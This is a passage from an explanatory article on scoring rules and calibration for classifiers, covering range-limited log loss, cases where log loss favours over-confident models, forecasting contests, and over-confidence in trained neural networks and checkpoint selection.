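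Flores and colleagues therefore keep the average and restrict it to a plausible range of cost ratios, from $a$ to $b$. For log loss, first move any probability outside the range to its nearer end, and call the result $\tilde p$. Integrating only from $a$ to $b$ then gives

$$\ln\frac{b}{\tilde p}\ \text{ if the patient is ill},\qquad \ln\frac{1-a}{1-\tilde p}\ \text{ if the patient is healthy}.$$

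With a range of 0.05 to 0.2, the loss for an ill patient given a probability of 0.1 is ln 2 ≈ 0.69. At 0.05 or less, it reaches its maximum of ln 4 ≈ 1.39, so even a mistake made with certainty can't dominate the average. The loss for a healthy patient is at most ln(0.95/0.8) ≈ 0.17. The score is proper but not strictly proper. If a patient's true risk is 0.01, every stated probability up to 0.05 has the same expected score, because no doctor with a treatment threshold in the range would treat.

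On the tests from the objection, the range-limited Brier score for 5% to 20% is 0.12 for the sensitive test and 0.18 for the specific one, the reverse of their order under the full Brier score. These values are twice the average regret over the range. Across the eight tests, models and fixed strategies in the original comparison, the new ranking is nearly the same as the one by net benefit at 5%. The exception is treating everyone, which does well at 5% but has no net benefit at 20%.

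The restriction can also change which model looks best on real data. Doctors can give women at high risk of breast cancer a preventive drug, tamoxifen, but guidelines disagree on whether to start at a risk of 1.66%, 2% or 3%. Flores and colleagues compared two logistic regressions with two versions of XGBoost, which builds many small trees one after another. They had adjusted the second version for a 2% threshold.

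| Model | AUC | Log loss | Log loss limited to 1.66–3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression without breast density | 0.601 | 0.156 | 0.0153 |
| Logistic regression with breast density | 0.606 | 0.156 | 0.0153 |
| XGBoost | 0.574 | 0.155 | 0.0153 |
| XGBoost adjusted for 2% | 0.591 | 0.193 | 0.0123 |

The adjusted model has the worst log loss of the four and the best range-limited log loss. The comparison uses one dataset and has no error bars, though the researchers report that the order stays the same under moderate changes to the range. The adjusted model would be a poor choice for anyone who needed accurate probabilities outside that range.

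Zhu, Zheng and Chan (2024), in *Weighted Brier Score*, answer the same objection by giving cost ratios less weight the further they are from the one experts consider right, rather than cutting off the range. Flores and colleagues object that this requires experts to say how quickly the weight should fall, which they find harder than naming a lowest and a highest plausible threshold.

### Which scores researchers report

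Flores and colleagues also used a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, to list the measures reported for yes/no classifiers in 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences. Accuracy appeared in 55.8% of the relevant papers at ICML, a large machine learning conference, and in 61.3% at FAccT, which covers fairness and accountability. At CHIL, a conference on machine learning in health care, 78.8% reported the AUC and 33.6% reported accuracy. The Brier score appeared in fewer than 15% of papers and log loss in fewer than 5%, although the paper later gives the 5% figure for all proper scoring rules at ICML.

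The pattern held with a stronger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers also checked a few papers by hand and found the counts for accuracy and AUC reliable. However, one paper may have used squared error only for training, which would make the count for squared error as an evaluation score doubtful.

Flores and colleagues conclude that the field mostly uses the wrong scores, because in most real uses the costs are uncertain and each decision is separate from the others. The counts show that researchers rarely report proper scores with more than one threshold, but there is weaker support for the claim about real uses. Sonnet also classified the kind of decision in each paper and labeled most as separate, but Flores and colleagues left this out of their summary because the classification required more complex reasoning.

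## When log loss prefers the over-confident classifier

Log loss seems unlikely ever to rank an over-confident model above one that separates the classes better, because for any single model it penalises over-confidence more than under-confidence.

### What over-confidence costs one model

Suppose a yes/no classifier is right 80% of the time. The table shows how much each stated confidence adds to the expected log loss, compared with the calibrated confidence of 0.80.

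| Confidence | Added log loss | Added Brier score | Added 0/1 loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.61 | 0.083 | 0.036 | 0 |
| 0.70 | 0.026 | 0.010 | 0 |
| 0.88 | 0.026 | 0.006 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.044 | 0.010 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.429 | 0.036 | 0 |

When the true probability is 0.80, forecasts of 0.90 and 0.70 are both off by ten points, but the first adds 0.044 to expected log loss and the second adds 0.026. When the error is 19 points, the penalty for over-confidence is about five times the penalty for under-confidence. The Brier score gives the same penalty in both directions, and 0/1 loss does not penalize these errors at all.

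The slope of the expected log loss, from the second section, explains the difference. If the true probability is $q$ and the model states $p$, the slope is $(p-q)/(p(1-p))$. Equal steps away from $q=0.8$ give numerators of equal size, but the denominator shrinks towards $p=1$, so the loss climbs faster on that side. Machete (2011), in *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules*, proved that this holds for every true probability above 0.5, and that each understatement has the same expected log loss as some smaller overstatement. Here, stating 0.70 gives the same expected log loss as stating about 0.88. Log loss therefore ranks a model that states 0.89 below one that states 0.70, while the Brier score ranks it above because 0.89 is closer to 0.8.

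The asymmetry vanishes at a true probability of 0.5 and reverses below it. If an event has a probability of 0.2, stating 0.3 gives a lower expected log loss than stating 0.1. On both sides of 0.5, log loss penalizes the error closer to 0.5 less. *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) defines a reward as having an over-confidence bias if, at every true probability, it penalizes overstating less than understating by the same amount, and an under-confidence bias if it penalizes overstating more. The Brier score and plain accuracy have neither bias. Log loss also has neither by this definition, because the direction it penalizes less changes at 0.5.

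The *spherical score* is the probability a forecast gave to the actual outcome, divided by the square root of the sum of the squared probabilities. It is strictly proper, but Machete showed that, unlike log loss, it penalises under-confidence more than over-confidence. If the true probability is 0.8, stating 0.7 lowers the expected spherical score by 0.0105, while stating 0.9 lowers it by only 0.0074.

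The same pattern appears in other kinds of forecasts. *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting* (2025) covers forecasts of continuous quantities, such as temperatures, retail sales and Covid-19 deaths. For these, log loss typically penalizes a spread that is too wide less than one that is too narrow by the same factor. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (Serafini, Naylor and colleagues, 2021) looks at very rare events. If an earthquake has a probability of 0.001, the Brier score ranks a forecast of 0 above any forecast higher than 0.002, whereas a forecast of 0 has an infinite expected log loss.

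### Why the claim needs two models

The claim therefore can't mean that log loss rewards a model for exaggerating. It has to be about two models, an over-confident one, B, and a rival, A, that separates the classes better. The decomposition from the third section shows what must be true for B to have the lower expected loss. Each model's loss is its calibration part plus its separation part, so B wins if and only if

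$$\text{cal}_A-\text{cal}_B>\text{sep}_B-\text{sep}_A.$$

A separates the classes better, and the calibration part of B's loss can't be negative, so B can win only if A's calibration part is larger than the gap in separation. If A is calibrated, its calibration part is zero and B can't win, whatever probabilities B outputs. This holds for every proper loss, including the Brier score.

But the inequality is about expected losses, so on a finite test set a calibrated model can score worse than an over-confident one by chance. This is more likely when it is compared with many over-confident models, because only one of them has to beat it. B can therefore rank first if its rival is miscalibrated, if the test set is small, or if someone picks the best of many models.

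### An under-confident rival

Suppose classifier A is always right and states a confidence of 0.70 each time, while classifier B is right 95% of the time and always states 0.99.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 0 | 0.05 |
| Log loss | 0.357 | 0.240 |
| Calibration part of log loss | 0.357 | 0.041 |
| Separation part of log loss | 0 | 0.199 |
| Brier score | 0.090 | 0.049 |

B has a lower total log loss than A, even though A separates the classes perfectly. A's loss is 0.357 on each of the twenty cases, for a total of 7.13. B's loss is 0.01 on each of nineteen cases and 4.61 on the one it gets wrong, for a total of 4.80.

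As B's confidence rises, each mistake adds more to its log loss, which exceeds A's above a confidence of about 0.9992 and is infinite at 1. Clipping can prevent B from losing its lead this way, because a floor of 0.001 keeps its log loss at or below 0.346 however confident it is. B would also lose its lead if A's confidence were 0.79 instead of 0.70, since A's log loss would then be 0.236.

The Brier score makes the problem worse here. Even if B stated a probability of 1 every time, its Brier score would be 0.05, still better than A's 0.09. The Brier score therefore ranks B first however over-confident B is, whereas log loss ranks A first once B is over-confident enough.

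The 0/1 loss ranks A first only because A's probabilities fall on the right side of the threshold. Suppose A instead gave every ill patient a probability of 0.45 and every healthy patient 0.05. It would still separate them perfectly, with an AUC of 1, but a threshold of 0.5 would classify everyone as healthy. If half the patients were ill, A's accuracy would be 50%, and B would rank first on accuracy too.

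Log loss can prefer B even when A is over-confident too. If A is right 96% of the time and states 0.9999, its log loss is 0.369, worse than B's 0.240, although B makes more mistakes. The car tree lost to the forest in the same way. The Brier score ranks A ahead of B, 0.040 to 0.049, because it penalizes a mistake made at 0.9999 only slightly more than one made at 0.99.

Whether the log loss ranking is a mistake depends on how the probabilities are used. Suppose half the patients are ill, B's errors split evenly between the ill and the healthy, and a doctor uses the stated probabilities without correcting them. At a cost ratio of 0.1, the doctor treats anyone with a probability of at least 0.1. A gives healthy patients a probability of 0.3, so the doctor treats everyone, at a cost of 0.05 per patient. With B the cost is 0.025. At a cost ratio of 0.5, the doctor makes no mistakes with A, while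 B still costs 0.025. B is therefore the better choice for someone who must use the raw probabilities at low cost ratios, and A is better for someone who can correct them first.

### Recalibrating before comparing

Recalibration removes this problem. Temperature scaling can move A's 0.70 arbitrarily close to 1, which brings its log loss toward 0. It moves B's 0.99 to 0.95, for a log loss of 0.199. A then ranks first, and the gap in log loss reflects the full difference in how well the two classifiers separate the classes.

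Ashukha, Lyzhov and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*, warn that comparing log losses without fitting the temperature first can produce an arbitrary ranking. They propose the calibrated log-likelihood, which is the log score after temperature scaling. To compute it without extra data, they split the test set into two random halves, fit the temperature on each half, and score the other half with it. They repeat this five times with new splits and average the results.

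*The Manokhin Probability Matrix* (2026) gives the reasoning: "Discrimination is the hard part. Calibration is the fixable part." The paper's formal claim that recalibration leaves the AUC unchanged also covers corrections with flat stretches, which can change it. For example, if an ill patient has a predicted probability of 0.4 and a healthy one 0.6, a correction that gives both 0.5 turns a wrongly ordered pair into a tie, which counts as half a correctly ordered pair.

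Recalibrating on a small sample can make log loss worse. Suppose A's true accuracy is 99% and someone fits its temperature on 100 held-out cases. There is a 37% chance that A gets them all right. If it does, the best-fitting temperature turns every confidence into 1, and the first mistake on new cases gives an infinite log loss. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado found a milder version of this problem on a public dataset about German credit applicants. An order-preserving correction fitted on separate data greatly improved the calibration curve of a simple linear model, but for tree-based models the correction can be step-like and increase their losses on the test set.

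It therefore makes sense to report the log loss before and after recalibration, together with the size of the held-out set. If the model with the higher loss has a large calibration error, the ranking may well reverse after recalibration. For AI systems that forecast events, *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) recommends reporting at least the Brier score, the log score and a measure of calibration, since every common measure has problems.

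### A small test set

Suppose two models make the same choices, and each choice is right with probability 0.9. One model states 0.9 and is calibrated, and the other states 0.99. The expected log loss is 0.325 for the calibrated model and 0.470 for the over-confident one, so with enough cases the calibrated model scores better.

To find how often it loses on a small test set, compare the two models case by case, as Serafini and colleagues do for earthquake forecasts. When the choice is right, the over-confident model gains $\ln(0.99/0.90)\approx 0.095$ on the other model. When the choice is wrong, it falls behind by $\ln(0.10/0.01)\approx 2.303$. If $e$ is the share of test cases with a wrong choice, the over-confident model is ahead when

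$$2.303\,e<0.095\,(1-e),\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad e<\frac{0.095}{0.095+2.303}\approx 0.040.$$

The over-confident classifier gets the better log loss only if its observed error share is below about 4%, although its true error rate is 10%. The Brier score has a higher break-even point, 5.5%. The two models state error probabilities of 0.10 and 0.01, and the Brier score favours whichever probability is closer to the observed share, so the break-even point is halfway between the two.

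The table gives the chance that the over-confident model wins. The number of errors follows a binomial distribution. For example, with ten cases the over-confident model wins only if there are no errors, which has probability $0.9^{10}\approx 0.35$.

| Test cases | Log loss | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 59% |
| 10 | 35% | 35% |
| 20 | 12% | 39% |
| 50 | 3.4% | 11% |
| 100 | 0.8% | 5.8% |

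The over-confident model never wins more often under log loss than under the Brier score, and with 20, 50 or 100 cases it wins far less often. Its chance of winning doesn't fall steadily as the number of cases grows, because errors come in whole numbers. With 25 cases, one error is 4%, just over the break-even point, and the model wins only 7% of the time. With 26 cases, one error is 3.8%, just under that point, so the model can make one error and still win. Its chance of winning rises to 25%, the same as under the Brier score.

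The 0/1 loss gives the over-confident and calibrated models the same score on every test set, so it never ranks one above the other.

The over-confident model can beat the calibrated one under all three scores even if it also makes more mistakes. Suppose it is right 85% of the time, the calibrated model is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. On ten cases, the over-confident model wins 29% of the time under log loss and 31% under the Brier score. Under accuracy, it wins 24% of the time and ties another 26%.

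Whether a test set is small depends on how rare the mistakes are. If an event has a probability of 0.001, a forecast of 0.0001 beats the correct forecast on log loss whenever none of 1,000 cases has the event, which happens 37% of the time. Serafini and colleagues chose 0.001 because it is comparable to the estimated probability of a strong earthquake near L'Aquila, Italy, in the days before one struck there.

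More cases solve the problem, and a confidence interval shows whether there are enough. Serafini and colleagues compute an interval for the expected difference between two scores and express no preference if it includes zero. For the models that state 0.9 and 0.99, the expected gap in log loss reaches 1.96 standard errors at about 95 cases, and the gap in Brier score at about 171. (In the last section's comparison of 0.8 with 0.6, the Brier score needed slightly fewer cases than log loss. The order changes here because log loss reacts strongly to a 0.99 that turns out wrong.)

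The usual way of computing the interval fails when the test set contains no errors. The over-confident model then gains exactly 0.095 on every case, so the measured differences don't vary, their standard error is zero, and the model seems certain to be better. It is safer to put an interval around the error rate instead. Ten cases without an error are compatible with a true error rate of up to about 26%, far above the break-even point of 4%, so they don't show which model is better. Rejecting an error rate of 4% at the usual 5% level takes about 74 cases in a row without an error.

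People face the same problem when they compare human forecasters. *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) considers a forecaster who is always off by ten percentage points on questions whose true probability is 0.5. Under the Brier score, this forecaster has a 16% chance of beating a perfect one over 100 questions and a 2% chance over 400. MacKay won his mathematics department's contest to predict the 2010 football World Cup by a margin of 0.002 over 64 matches. By his rule of thumb, the winner is almost certainly the best forecaster only if the margin is above 0.02, so he concludes that he probably got lucky.

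### The best of many models

Developers seldom compare only two models. They train many versions, with different settings or random seeds, and keep the one with the best score. Suppose twenty models are each right 90% of the time and each states 0.99. On 20 test cases, each has a 12% chance of making no mistakes. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one of them makes no mistakes is

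$$1-(1-0.9^{20})^{20}\approx 0.93.$$

That model's log loss on the test set is 0.01. A calibrated model that assigns probability 0.9 to its predictions can't get below 0.105, even if it makes no mistakes. However many such models are compared, one over-confident model with no test errors beats them all. On new cases, the over-confident model's expected log loss is 0.470.

With more test cases, the outcome depends on how many errors the luckiest models make. The next table gives the chance that the model with the best score is over-confident, assuming twenty over-confident and twenty calibrated models, all 90% accurate and with independent errors.

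| Test cases per model | Log loss | Brier score | 0/1 loss, ties broken at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 93% | 93% | 50% |
| 50 | 54% | 66% | 50% |
| 100 | 32% | 56% | 50% |

With a hundred test cases, a single over-confident model has less than a 1% chance of beating, on log loss, a calibrated one that makes the same choices. Picking the best of forty models raises the chance of an over-confident winner to 32%. Selection favors lucky runs, where the observed error rate is 4% or 5% instead of the true 10%, and a predicted probability of 0.99 is not a bad fit for such a run. The 0/1 loss doesn't favor over-confident models in this way, but the winner's test accuracy still overestimates its true accuracy.

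These numbers are too pessimistic for most real comparisons because they assume independent errors. Models trained on the same data tend to make the same mistakes, so twenty of them have fewer than twenty chances of a lucky run. The effect weakens as the errors become more alike, and if all the models make the same choices, the probabilities match those in the earlier table for two models.

The remedy is to test the winner on fresh cases that were not used to select it. To avoid choosing an over-confident model in the first place, developers can recalibrate all the models on a separate set before comparing them. Recalibrating on the test cases would make things worse, because when a model classifies every case correctly, the temperature that minimizes log loss turns a calibrated 0.9 into 1.

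Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, simulated the same effect in contests between people. Each contest had 300 entrants and 100 questions, and the entrants' typical errors in probability ranged evenly from 0 to 30 points. Under the Brier score, an entrant whose error is five points smaller than a rival's beats that rival about 75% of the time. But the winner was most likely to be around the hundredth most accurate entrant, and the most accurate entrant never won. The best few forecasters give nearly the same answers, so they get nearly the same score, and none of them is likely to get a much better one by luck. Less accurate forecasters' answers vary more, and some happen to land closer to the actual outcomes.

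Aldous works through a simple case in which random scatter in an entrant's forecasts amounts to over-confidence. If every question has a true probability of 0.5, a perfect forecaster has a total Brier score of exactly 25 over 100 questions. An entrant who states 0.4 or 0.6 at random expects a score of 26, with a standard deviation of about 1, and beats the perfect forecaster about 14% of the time. Log loss would not lower that chance, because under either score the entrant needs at least 56 outcomes to match the side he favored.

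The paradox depends on the field of entrants. When Aldous raised everyone's error by 10 or 15 points, so that no entrant was nearly perfect, the more accurate entrants were again more likely to win, though less clearly than one would expect. He also notes that real forecasters who read the same evidence tend to err in the same direction, unlike his simulated ones.

### Contests that pay only the winner

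The exaggeration discussed so far was unintentional. In a contest with one prize, entrants have a reason to exaggerate their confidence on purpose, even if the organisers use a strictly proper score. Honest probabilities give the best expected score, but entrants want the best chance of coming first.

*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with two forecasters, one who believes an event has a probability of 0.8 and one who believes 0.9. If both are honest, the first scores better only if the event doesn't happen, so she gives herself a 20% chance of winning. If she states 0.95 instead, she wins if the event happens, which she thinks has an 80% chance. This is true under both log loss and the Brier score, because for a single yes/no event both favour the higher forecast if the event happens and the lower one if it doesn't.

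Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, analysed forecasters who care about both their score and beating a rival. These forecasters typically do best by moving their stated probabilities towards 0 or 1. Even if their private probabilities are perfectly calibrated, they will seem over-confident to an observer who treats the stated probabilities as their true beliefs. The observer can still recover good probabilities by working out how much the competition distorts the stated ones and correcting for it.

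This problem occurs in real contests. Kaggle, a platform for machine learning contests, holds one every year on the games of the main American college basketball tournament. Andrew Landgraf, who won in 2017, explained that he modelled both the games and the forecasts his competitors were likely to submit, then searched for the submission with the best chance of finishing in the top five. This is sensible for an entrant, but the probabilities he submitted were not his best estimates of who would win.

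*Equilibria in Large Position-Optimization Games* (Frongillo, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) covers the case of very many entrants who all know the true probability. If an event has a probability of 0.7 and there are 200 entrants, then in equilibrium, where no entrant can gain by changing only their own forecast, 140 state a probability of 1 and 60 state 0. Each has a 0.5% chance of winning (0.7 shared among 140, or 0.3 shared among 60). An entrant who states the true probability can never win, because someone always has a perfect score. The winner is over-confident and lucky, and only the split among all the entrants shows the true probability.

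With ten yes/no questions, this theorem applies only if there are more than about a thousand entrants, and with 100 questions only if there are more than 10³⁰. It therefore describes contests with few questions.

*Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) shows that a forecaster can benefit from misreporting her probabilities even in a long contest, contrary to Aldous's claim that honesty is best in the long run. The distortion can also be toward under-confidence. In the paper's example, one forecaster knows the right answer to every question with probability 0.9, and all the others state 0.5. If she states 0.9, she beats them under the Brier score as long as fewer than 30% of the outcomes go against her. If she states 0.7, that limit rises to 40%. Her expected score is worse but her chance of winning is better, so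 she does best to be under-confident, however many questions there are. The same is true under log loss, where the limits are about 27% and 40%.

Monroe and colleagues compare this to sport, where a team that is behind takes long shots and a team that is ahead slows the game down. MacKay, who was leading with a few matches to go in 2010, likewise switched to more cautious probabilities than he had calculated. They turned out to be almost the same as the bookmakers' probabilities, which the man in second place had been using all along. Monroe and colleagues also found that two contestants stay approximately honest when each has a real chance of winning and is uncertain enough about the other's forecasts and the outcomes.

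Log loss does punish one form of exaggeration, false certainty, in a contest with many questions. After 2014 MacKay's department switched from the Brier score to the log score. Some players still put all their probability on one outcome towards the end and finished with a score of minus infinity. Under the Brier score, a player who is certain and wrong about one match loses at most 1 point, which they can sometimes make up.

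Scoring by accuracy removes the reason to exaggerate but creates another distortion. Suppose ten entrants all believe that an event has a probability of 0.8, and the organisers draw lots between those who tie. If all ten answer "yes", each has a 10% chance of the prize. An entrant who switches to "no" wins alone if the event doesn't happen, which he believes has a 20% chance, so he doubles his chance of the prize by giving the answer he thinks is probably wrong.

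A better remedy is for the organisers to pay each forecaster his own score minus the average score of the others, as Kilgour and Gerchak (2004) propose in *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules*. He can't affect the others' scores, so he does best by forecasting honestly, and better forecasters still earn more.

Witkowski and colleagues adapted this to a single prize. They proved that no deterministic rule for picking the winner can make an honest forecast strictly better than every other forecast, because such a rule has finitely many possible results, while a forecaster can give infinitely many forecasts. They instead use a lottery that gives forecasters with better scores a better chance of winning. With two forecasters, each one's chance is one half plus half the difference between their own score and the other's. The scores must lie between 0 and 1, so they use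 one such as one minus the Brier score. Log loss would not work without clipping.

In the example with beliefs of 0.8 and 0.9, the first forecaster now estimates that she has a 50.5% chance of winning if she states 0.8 and a 49.4% chance if she states 0.95. Honesty gives her the better chance, but the lottery hardly favours the better forecaster on one event. With many independent events, Witkowski and colleagues run a lottery for each and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of events grows, the chance that the most accurate forecaster gets the prize approaches 1.

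## What trained networks show, and what recalibrating first changes

A neural network often learns to classify nearly all its training cases correctly well before training ends. Its error rate on those cases then has little room to improve, but its log loss can still fall because it stays above 0 until the true class has a probability of 1. Further training can lower log loss just by making the network more confident in predictions that are already right.

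### Rising log loss, falling error

Suppose a network answers every yes/no question in its training data correctly, with log-odds of 2 for the right answer (a confidence of 0.88). Doubling the weights of its last layer doubles the log-odds, which lowers the training loss from 0.127 to 0.018 without changing any answers. On new cases the network still makes some mistakes, and the doubling makes it more confident in those too.

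The table shows such a network at three stages, with log-odds of 2, 4 and 6. The network also gets slightly better at the task over these stages.

| Stage | Confidence | Training log loss | Test error | Test log loss | Test log loss after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.881 | 0.127 | 10% | 0.327 | 0.325 |
| Middle | 0.982 | 0.018 | 9% | 0.378 | 0.303 |
| Late | 0.998 | 0.002 | 8% | 0.482 | 0.279 |

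The test log loss rises by almost half, even though the late network separates the classes best. Temperature scaling reverses the order of the three stages.

In 2017, Guo and colleagues saw a real network's log loss get worse while its accuracy improved. They trained a 110-layer ResNet, a common design for deep image classifiers, on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories. They used stochastic depth, which skips random layers during training. At epoch 250, where an epoch is one pass through the training data, they cut the step size tenfold, and both the test error and the test log loss dropped at once. The log loss then rose again while the test error fell from 29% to 27%.

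They also found that deeper and wider networks had lower error but worse calibration. Strengthening weight decay, a penalty on large weights, kept improving calibration well past the strength that gave the best accuracy. They did not claim to have shown cause and effect.

To find where the extra log loss comes from, Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, trained a 50-layer ResNet for 350 epochs on CIFAR-10, a similar collection with ten categories, and tracked the correctly and wrongly classified test images separately. After the step size dropped at epoch 150, the log loss on the correctly classified images kept falling. The entire rise in test log loss came from the wrongly classified images, as in the example above. They attribute the growing confidence to growing weights, since the log loss on the training cases can reach 0 only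 if the weights grow without limit.

Their remedy was to train on a different loss, the *focal loss*, which for a true class with probability $p_y$ is

$$-(1-p_y)^{\gamma}\ln p_y,$$

where the developer chooses $\gamma$. With $\gamma=2$ and $p_y=0.9$, the factor in front is 0.01, so training gains almost nothing by raising the probability further. The test log loss of the networks that they trained this way stayed low to the end, while that of the network trained on log loss rose markedly.

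However, focal loss is not a proper loss. If an event has a true probability of 0.8 and $\gamma=1$, the expected focal loss is lowest when the model predicts about 0.69. Training with focal loss therefore pushes a network towards under-confidence, which can offset the over-confidence that comes from fitting the training cases too closely. If that is all it does, temperature scaling could make the same correction after training. Berta and colleagues cite a 2021 paper by Wang, Feng and Zhang which found that changing the training loss can improve calibration before recalibration but not after it. Mukhoti and colleagues disagree, and report that their best-calibrated networks came from combining focal loss with temperature scaling.

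*Do Not Imitate, Reinforce* (Kallel, Tölle and colleagues, 2026) keeps the log score but changes how the network learns from it. Its image classifier starts from equal probabilities for all classes and revises them in several steps, earning a reward at each step equal to the increase in the log probability of the true class. As in ordinary training, the best possible prediction is the true class probabilities. But ordinary training pushes every prediction towards its label for as long as any gap remains, whereas this method moves a prediction only while random variations of it earn noticeably different rewards. Over 1,000 epochs on CIFAR-10, accuracy rose ahead of confidence, and calibration improved during training and then held steady. This suggests that the over-confidence comes from how the network approaches the log score's target, not from the target itself.

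### Networks trained on each case only once

This kind of over-confidence depends on training on the same cases more than once. When a network first processes a training case, its loss on that case is a loss on new data, and unjustified confidence raises that loss as much as it would on a test set. The training loss becomes misleading only when the network trains on the same cases again.

This limits how widely the 2017 result applies, since its networks went through tens of thousands of images hundreds of times. Developers now pretrain large models on huge datasets, often in a single pass. Berta and colleagues cite several studies, including OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, in which such models were well calibrated without any correction. The problem returns when developers fine-tune these models, because they usually go through a small dataset several times. Berta and colleagues cite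 three papers from 2024 and 2025 which found that well-calibrated pretrained models tend to lose their calibration during fine-tuning. Repeated passes also remain standard for tabular data, where each case is a row of attributes, like the cars in the first section.

Repetition can return in pretraining too, if developers run short of new text. In *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained two kinds of model on small amounts of text repeated many times. They compared autoregressive models, which predict each token from the ones before it, with diffusion models, which learn to fill in tokens hidden at random places. As the repetitions added up, the autoregressive models' log loss on held-out text began to rise, but their benchmark scores kept improving.

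To find out why, Ni and colleagues followed one autoregressive model with a billion parameters through 64 passes over 1.5 billion tokens. A language model answers a multiple-choice question by choosing the option with the lowest log loss. After the model began to overfit, log loss rose on the correct options but rose faster on the wrong ones, so the gap between them kept widening.

For example, suppose a question has four options. Early in training the correct option has a log loss of 10 and each wrong one has 11. Later these rise to 12 and 14. The model is now worse at predicting the text of the correct answer. But if we convert the losses into probabilities for the four options, the correct one goes from

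$$\frac{1}{1+3e^{-1}}\approx 0.48\qquad\text{to}\qquad\frac{1}{1+3e^{-2}}\approx 0.71,$$

so the log loss for choosing among the options falls from 0.74 to 0.34. In this example log loss and accuracy don't disagree at all, as long as both concern the same question, which is which option is right.

This matters for the paper's other results, where held-out loss was measured on web text and accuracy on exam-like benchmarks. When Ni and colleagues trained models on text of low, medium and high quality, benchmark scores improved with quality, but the models trained on medium-quality text had the lowest held-out loss. They attribute the mismatch to over-confidence. Another possible reason is that the held-out text came from a different collection than the training text and may have resembled the medium-quality text most.

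The diffusion models also overfitted, but later. One with a billion parameters trained on a billion tokens 480 times and reached 56% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the right continuation of a passage, and 33% on MMLU. The autoregressive models reached 41% and 29%. With only half a billion tokens, repeated 192 times, benchmark scores eventually got worse too.

### Which checkpoint to keep

Developers usually save a copy of the network, called a *checkpoint*, after every epoch and keep the one that scores best on a validation set, a group of cases held out for this purpose. If log loss starts to worsen before accuracy does, the choice of score determines which checkpoint they keep.

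Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *Don't stop me now*, measured how much this matters. They trained a 50-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and on TinyImageNet, which has 200 categories, and small networks with a single hidden layer on 26 tabular datasets. For each run, they computed how far the test accuracy of the checkpoint chosen on the validation set fell below the best test accuracy of any checkpoint, as a share of that best accuracy. They did this both with training run to the end, where the score only chose among the finished checkpoints, and with training stopped as soon as the score had gone 20 epochs without improving.

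The table gives the 95th percentile of the shortfall for networks trained on log loss, so one run in twenty did at least this badly. C-Loss is a smooth loss with an upper limit, so a few confident mistakes can't dominate the average.

| Data | Training | Chosen by log loss | Chosen by accuracy | Chosen by C-Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images | to the end | 0.183 | 0.018 | 0.016 |
| Images | stopped early | 0.183 | 0.030 | 0.016 |
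| Tabular | to the end | 0.125 | 0.104 | 0.193 |
| Tabular | stopped early | 0.171 | 0.198 | 0.163 |

If the best checkpoint of an image classifier has an accuracy of 80%, a shortfall of 0.183 means keeping one with 65%, and a shortfall of 0.018 means keeping one with 78.6%. Choosing by log loss therefore gave up a lot of accuracy on images. C-Loss's strong results there fit what Mukhoti and colleagues found, since its upper limit removes most of the effect of images the classifier gets confidently wrong.

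On tabular data the difference was small when training ran to the end, and it reversed when the score also decided when to stop. The reversal is probably because accuracy changes in steps. The smallest of these datasets has 1,000 cases, with 135 used for validation, so accuracy could change only in steps of 0.74 percentage points. The stopping rule counted a tie as no improvement, so twenty epochs often pass without a new best accuracy even when the network is still improving. Log loss also reflects smaller gains.

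Apicella and colleagues conclude that no score is best in every setting, and their results support this. The size of the shortfalls is less certain. They are measured from the highest of many test accuracies, up to 20,000 for the tabular networks. Because the accuracies are noisy, the highest is partly luck, and even a perfect way of choosing would seem to fall short. They also trained the image networks without data augmentation (random crops, flips and similar changes to the pictures), which makes overfitting worse. Berta and colleagues used augmentation, and on CIFAR-10 their average test accuracy was only about half a percentage point lower when they chose the epoch by log loss than by accuracy.

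### Choosing the epoch after temperature scaling

If log loss starts rising early only because the network has become over-confident, developers can correct the over-confidence before choosing a checkpoint, as Ranjan, Garg and colleagues proposed in *Post-hoc reversal* (2024). According to Berta and colleagues, the paper showed that validation loss behaves differently after the model's outputs are transformed, for example by temperature scaling. This step can reverse which of two checkpoints looks better. Choosing by the transformed loss improved both image classifiers and language models fine-tuned to follow instructions.

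Berta and colleagues explain the gain by splitting log loss into a calibration part and a separation part. The two parts reach their lowest points at different epochs, so the epoch with the lowest total is usually best for neither. The researchers therefore fit a temperature after every epoch and keep the epoch with the lowest validation log loss after temperature scaling.

Berta and colleagues tested this with an 18-layer ResNet and a Wide ResNet, a variant with wider layers, on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. They trained each network ten times, for 300 epochs each time. The table gives the average test log loss. They applied temperature scaling to every final model, so only the choice of epoch differs between the columns.

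| Dataset | Network | Epoch chosen by log loss | By log loss after temperature scaling | By accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 0.161 | 0.154 | 0.155 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | 0.123 | 0.120 | 0.122 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 1.015 | 0.983 | 1.001 |
| CIFAR-100 | Wide ResNet | 0.798 | 0.771 | 0.791 |
| SVHN | ResNet-18 | 0.120 | 0.119 | 0.124 |
| SVHN | Wide ResNet | 0.109 | 0.109 | 0.112 |

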